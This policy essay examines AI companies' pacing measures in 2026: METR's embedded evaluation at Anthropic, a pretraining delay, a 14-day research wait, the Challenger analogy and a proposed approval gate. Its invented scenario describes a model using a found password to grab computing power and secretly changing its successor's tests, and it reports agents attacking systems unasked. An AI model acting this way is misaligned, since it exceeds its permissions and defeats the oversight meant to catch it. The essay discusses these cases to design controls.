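Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the company Hugging Face. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, democratic countries to agree on limits, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. Of these steps, only the first bound Anthropic. Landemore and Tang report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same pledge about evaluators within hours.

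In October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes six people with company equipment and desks. They are the nearest thing in the AI industry to the social scientists who worked in nanotechnology laboratories, such as Erik Fisher, who spent 33 months helping engineers notice choices they were making. METR's staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, instead spent eleven weeks examining how fast Anthropic's research was going, and then told the public what they thought. They held about fifteen interviews, studied internal data and took no payment, though Anthropic let them use its models free.

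When Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed an internal document for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto the whole review but removed nothing. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that under the new arrangement Anthropic cannot block METR's conclusions. It can still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers could therefore see METR's verdict but could not check it.

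On 30 November Amodei announced two more measures in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and usually the longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better alignment and better protection against theft of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports.

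Under the other measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for capabilities research, meaning research to make future models more capable.

| Decision | Who sets the criteria | Who can say no | What outsiders learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to slow down | Nobody yet | Each company, for itself | Amodei's reasons |
| Access for evaluators | METR chooses its methods, and Anthropic sets the risk thresholds | Anthropic | METR's conclusions and the evidence Anthropic leaves in |
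| Training delay | Anthropic | Anthropic | The purpose and the minimum length |
| 14-day wait | Anthropic | Nobody, because the wait ends by itself | The rule, in advance |

The training delay comes closest to a stage gate, because training is supposed to begin only when security and alignment are good enough. But in the SPICE geoengineering project, the funder wrote the criteria and controlled the funding, whereas Anthropic does both itself. The 14-day wait ends after a fixed time, so a model that did something alarming on the third day would still become available for research on the fifteenth unless Anthropic chose to intervene.

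### How much time the decisions buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled both measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the group thinks is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's other research continues during the six weeks, so most of the time is not lost. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company may lose its lead in six weeks without much change to when someone builds a dangerous model, so both assessments can be true.

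The estimate weakens the case for the delay as a way to slow AI down much more than the case for it as a way to protect a model from theft. If Anthropic's security is better in January than it was in November, the delay will have achieved one of its main purposes.

The group thought the 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout a period of rapid progress. It estimated that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants a law to require a longer wait, of 60 to 90 days at first, which the group expects to delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by about three and a half to five months. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait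 by 126. They used the AI Futures Project's own model, so this is not independent support. They say the effect is modest because researchers would keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. The comparison is fair if the wait is meant to prevent an accident by itself. The wait is more useful as a trial of a procedure that a law might later extend, and Lifland also values it as practice.

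### How warning signs become normal

A company that sets its own criteria can also reinterpret them. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how this happens. The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets.

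Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find that they broke them to keep to the schedule. Engineers first saw a damaged O-ring after a flight in November 1981. The design did not allow for any damage, so they investigated, found what seemed to be a margin of safety and classified the risk as acceptable. When later flights came back with more damage, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted. Each decision looked reasonable, but they accepted slightly more damage each time. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

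On the night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence. The engineers had worrying observations but could not prove a link with temperature, and by then everyone was used to asking for proof that a launch was unsafe. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation, and the senior officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument. Vaughan also blamed schedule pressure and what she called structural secrecy, meaning that information about the seals lost its force as it passed through the organisation.

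Knowing about the pattern is evidently not enough to prevent it. NASA changed its procedures but still lost the shuttle Columbia in 2003, after years of treating damage from falling foam as a maintenance problem.

Anthropic's reports on its own research contain some of the same elements. In the public version of its August 2026 report, the company said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below a factor of two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already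 crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed the previous report and found that its evidence, including a staff survey, did not adequately support its conclusion.

None of this shows that Anthropic has normalised a danger. The company let METR read the private version, whereas NASA's engineers had no such outside reader. But when an estimate falls just under a limit and the public version omits the doubts about it, a similar judgement becomes easier to make the next time.

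### An illustration: may the model run the research?

The company, model and numbers in this example are invented. The company has trained a model that could choose experiments, write the code, start the runs and decide what to try next, while staff read summaries. Its previous model did these things only when a researcher asked. Managers must decide whether to hand this work over to the new model.

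A CTA analyst would begin by interviewing the enactors, who are pursuing the technology, and the comparative selectors, who weigh it against alternatives. The enactors include the head of research, the investors and the firm that rents out the computers. The comparative selectors include the security staff, an insurer, a regulator and a bank that expects to use the next model. Junior researchers who could lose their jobs may be selectors too. The alignment team could belong to either group, because it worries about the model but also wants to use it for safety research.

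The analyst would then look for commitments that are about to become hard to reverse:

- The company plans to stop hiring junior researchers. In two years, few of its staff may know how to run experiments without the model.
- It will train the next model on data that this one produces. Removing a hidden fault would mean training again.
- It is about to sign a five-year contract for enough computing power to keep the model busy.
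- It has promised investors a release date that it can meet only with the model's help.

A safety review would probably miss the first and last of these, which look like matters for the personnel and finance departments.

Next, the analyst would write scenarios. In one, the company lets the model run experiments on a small cluster of computers, and staff check every experiment. After a rival announces that it is doing the same, the head of research enlarges the cluster, and staff now check one experiment in twenty. One night the model finds a password in an old file and uses it to get more computing power. Engineers see no damage, cancel the password and record the event as minor. It happens twice more, and by then they have a standard form for recording it. When the insurer asks about serious incidents, the company truthfully answers that it has recorded none. Later a reviewer discovers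 that the model has been changing the tests for its successor. Nobody knows how long this has been happening, and switching the model off would mean missing the release date.

In the other scenario, an outside body controls the decision and withholds approval for now because staff overlooked too many faults in a trial. The company goes back to its older model. Some teams use the new one anyway and describe their work as debugging, and the outside body spends three weeks deciding what counts as research. The rival, which has no such check, releases its model first and hires two of the company's best scientists. The company improves its monitoring and passes after ten weeks. The bank then asks the rival for the same certificate, and the rival has to decide whether the bank's business justifies getting one.

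Participants would debate these stories in a workshop before anyone set the criteria. The first story suggests that staff should not be able to downgrade incidents, and the second suggests that someone must define in advance what counts as research. A gate might then have four conditions.

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| Staff can spot sabotage | Outside testers hide 300 faults in the model's work, and reviewers must find them all |
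| The company can stop | Every three months, research continues for two weeks without the model |
| People control the safeguards | The model cannot change its own permissions, its monitoring or the tests for its successor |
| Incidents stay serious | Any unauthorised action suspends the permission until the gate's holder accepts an explanation |

If reviewers find all 300 faults, they can be 95% confident of missing no more than about 1% of similar ones. This estimate may not apply to faults hidden by a capable model, which might hide them differently from the people who planted these. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to escape human control, and that companies may have trained models to do well on the existing tests. She wants the evidence made public so that other researchers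 can find the flaws. The gate's holder should therefore publish the method and the results, even if it withholds the examples.

The holder must not depend on the company. The Decoder describes a law proposed by Anthropic under which each developer would hire an evaluator with no financial ties to it, and a system of ratings and assignments would stop developers from seeking out a lenient one. In this example, a levy on every frontier company pays for the holder, and a regulator appoints its members. Most are technical specialists, but some come from outside the industry, because how much risk to accept is partly a question of values. The members answer "yes", "not yet" or "no" within 30 days, because SPICE suffered from both a vague verdict and an open-ended wait.

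The holder also needs the power to withhold something the AI company wants. A law could require the holder's approval before the company uses the model for research. Without a law, the firm that supplies the computers could agree by contract to release the extra capacity only after the holder approves, though the AI company could cancel the contract or find another supplier.

### Speed, secrecy, competition and money

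Speed is the most obvious obstacle. The Colmar vine committee worked for seven years, and van Merkerk needed interviews and two rounds of preparation before each afternoon workshop. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were quick by comparison, but at twice the earlier rate of progress, they covered as much progress as 22 weeks had before. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck to further acceleration. Amodei also complains that politics is slow in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing governments to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a day to say hello.

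An assessment that starts when a model is finished will therefore be late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst risks arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before release. Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it stands to benefit from this conclusion, but the point holds for any model that helps to build its successor. A standing panel could work fast enough if it agreed on criteria in advance for a type of decision, such as handing research over to models, and then only had to apply them to each model.

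Secrecy is harder to deal with. CTA relies on developers telling outsiders what they are planning, and even the drug companies that te Kulve approached were wary of discussing their research. At an AI company, openness can cause harm as well as embarrassment. If METR had published how Anthropic sped up its research, rivals could have copied the methods, which would have sped up the race. A few outsiders can read everything under confidentiality rules, as METR does, and they learn a lot. But the bank, the insurer and the public then have to trust their conclusions, although in CTA these selectors are supposed to ask the questions themselves.

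In nanomedicine, competing companies waited for one another to move, and te Kulve tried to get them started, whereas AI companies are afraid to stop. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. A workshop might help rivals find terms they could all accept, but competition law limits what they may agree to, and Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination would need government support.

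He places more trust in imitation. When Anthropic recruits someone who admires one of its safety practices, he asks them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in the practice. OpenAI's quick pledge on evaluators fits this account. But Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which encourages others to race as well as to imitate. Imitation also works best for practices that put little burden on a company, and letting an outsider refuse permission could be a heavy one.

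Private funding removes the means of control that worked on SPICE. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest such sale on record. Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later, so a company with public shareholders can still be cautious. But those shareholders are mostly enactors, and a chief executive who wants to delay again will have to explain it to them.

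Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR is small, some of its staff have close friends at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the arrangement. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal powers. Gyges is right that METR cannot stop Anthropic, but embedded analysts have never been able to do much more than embarrass their hosts. METR can do that, and it has published findings that Anthropic would presumably have preferred to be different.

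### Law, lost benefits and present harms

If the risk is catastrophic, a process that depends on the company's consent may be the wrong tool. Collingridge's advice to make small mistakes and correct them assumes that someone will be left to correct them. Lifland and his colleagues, like Amodei, support a government power to block releases and internal use. They expect officials to face disputed judgements about risk, because the science is so poor, but think this is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. They would rather limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research than make each model pass a safety test. An inspector can measure computing power, whereas the first condition in the illustration depends on how well someone hides faults.

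American law would not bind Chinese developers. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of them, and Lifland's group thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, which would require an international agreement. On this view, a gate at one company could serve at most as practice for broader controls. The argument for law is convincing on who should be able to say no, but it is less helpful on what to ask first. Officials writing criteria would need something like the interviews and scenarios in the illustration to find out which commitments matter.

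State intervention can also lack openness. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing security concerns that it did not define. Such an order stops a company more effectively than METR can, but outsiders learn even less from it.

Others fear the harm that controls could do by slowing AI down. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". Amodei takes this concern seriously because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. If AI were to produce a treatment that saved 10,000 lives a year, a six-week delay would mean about 1,150 more deaths. Waymo's safety record shows that such losses can be real.

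The sum depends on what the gate delays. The gate in the illustration leaves existing models available to doctors and biologists, and the company can continue its research with the older model. It delays only the benefits of future models, by weeks, and a serious accident could delay them much longer if governments reacted with a ban. The objection is stronger against gates that open slowly for no good reason or that apply to every use of AI alike.

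A third group thinks that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people whom AI is already harming. When an open letter in 2023 called for a pause in AI development, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues replied that it ignored the exploitation of workers, the mass taking of data and the growing power of a few companies. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reading about existential risk made people more worried about it but no less worried about present harms.

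That is good evidence about readers, but it does not show how companies and legislators divide their time. All of Anthropic's measures in the table deal with loss of control, theft or misuse, and none with the jobs that automated research would replace or the towns that would supply its electricity. The illustration shares this fault, because its analyst noticed the junior researchers but no condition of the gate protects them. Adding such a condition would be a mistake if it meant trading their jobs against the detection of sabotage, so they need to negotiate separately with the company, preferably before it signs the five-year contract for computers.

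### Government evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft of a bill in the American Congress with one Republican backer, would turn part of Anthropic's experiment into law. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies and create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026), it would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow and make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties.

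The draft does better than any of Anthropic's measures on two of the questions in the table, because the government would write the criteria and a company could not dismiss the evaluators or overrule a refusal. It is less certain that outsiders would learn the reasons for decisions, since officials can keep secrets at least as well as companies can. Amodei asks for "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent arbitrary decisions, and that process should include a duty to publish reasons.

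The choice of the Commerce Department warrants some suspicion because the department exists largely to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission combined promotion with licensing, and that ended badly. The draft would at least leave stronger state laws in force, so a state could act if the federal regulator became too friendly with the industry.

Most of the bill's measures would not start until 18 months after Congress passed it. At the pace METR measured at Anthropic, a company would make about as much progress in that time as it previously made in three years. By then, companies will probably have decided how much of their research to hand over to models, and evaluators would be inspecting an arrangement that is already hard to change. Until the measures start, evaluators have only voluntary access. METR's staff could use it to record what a company would need to keep in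 case a regulator later told it to stop, such as people who can still run an experiment themselves.
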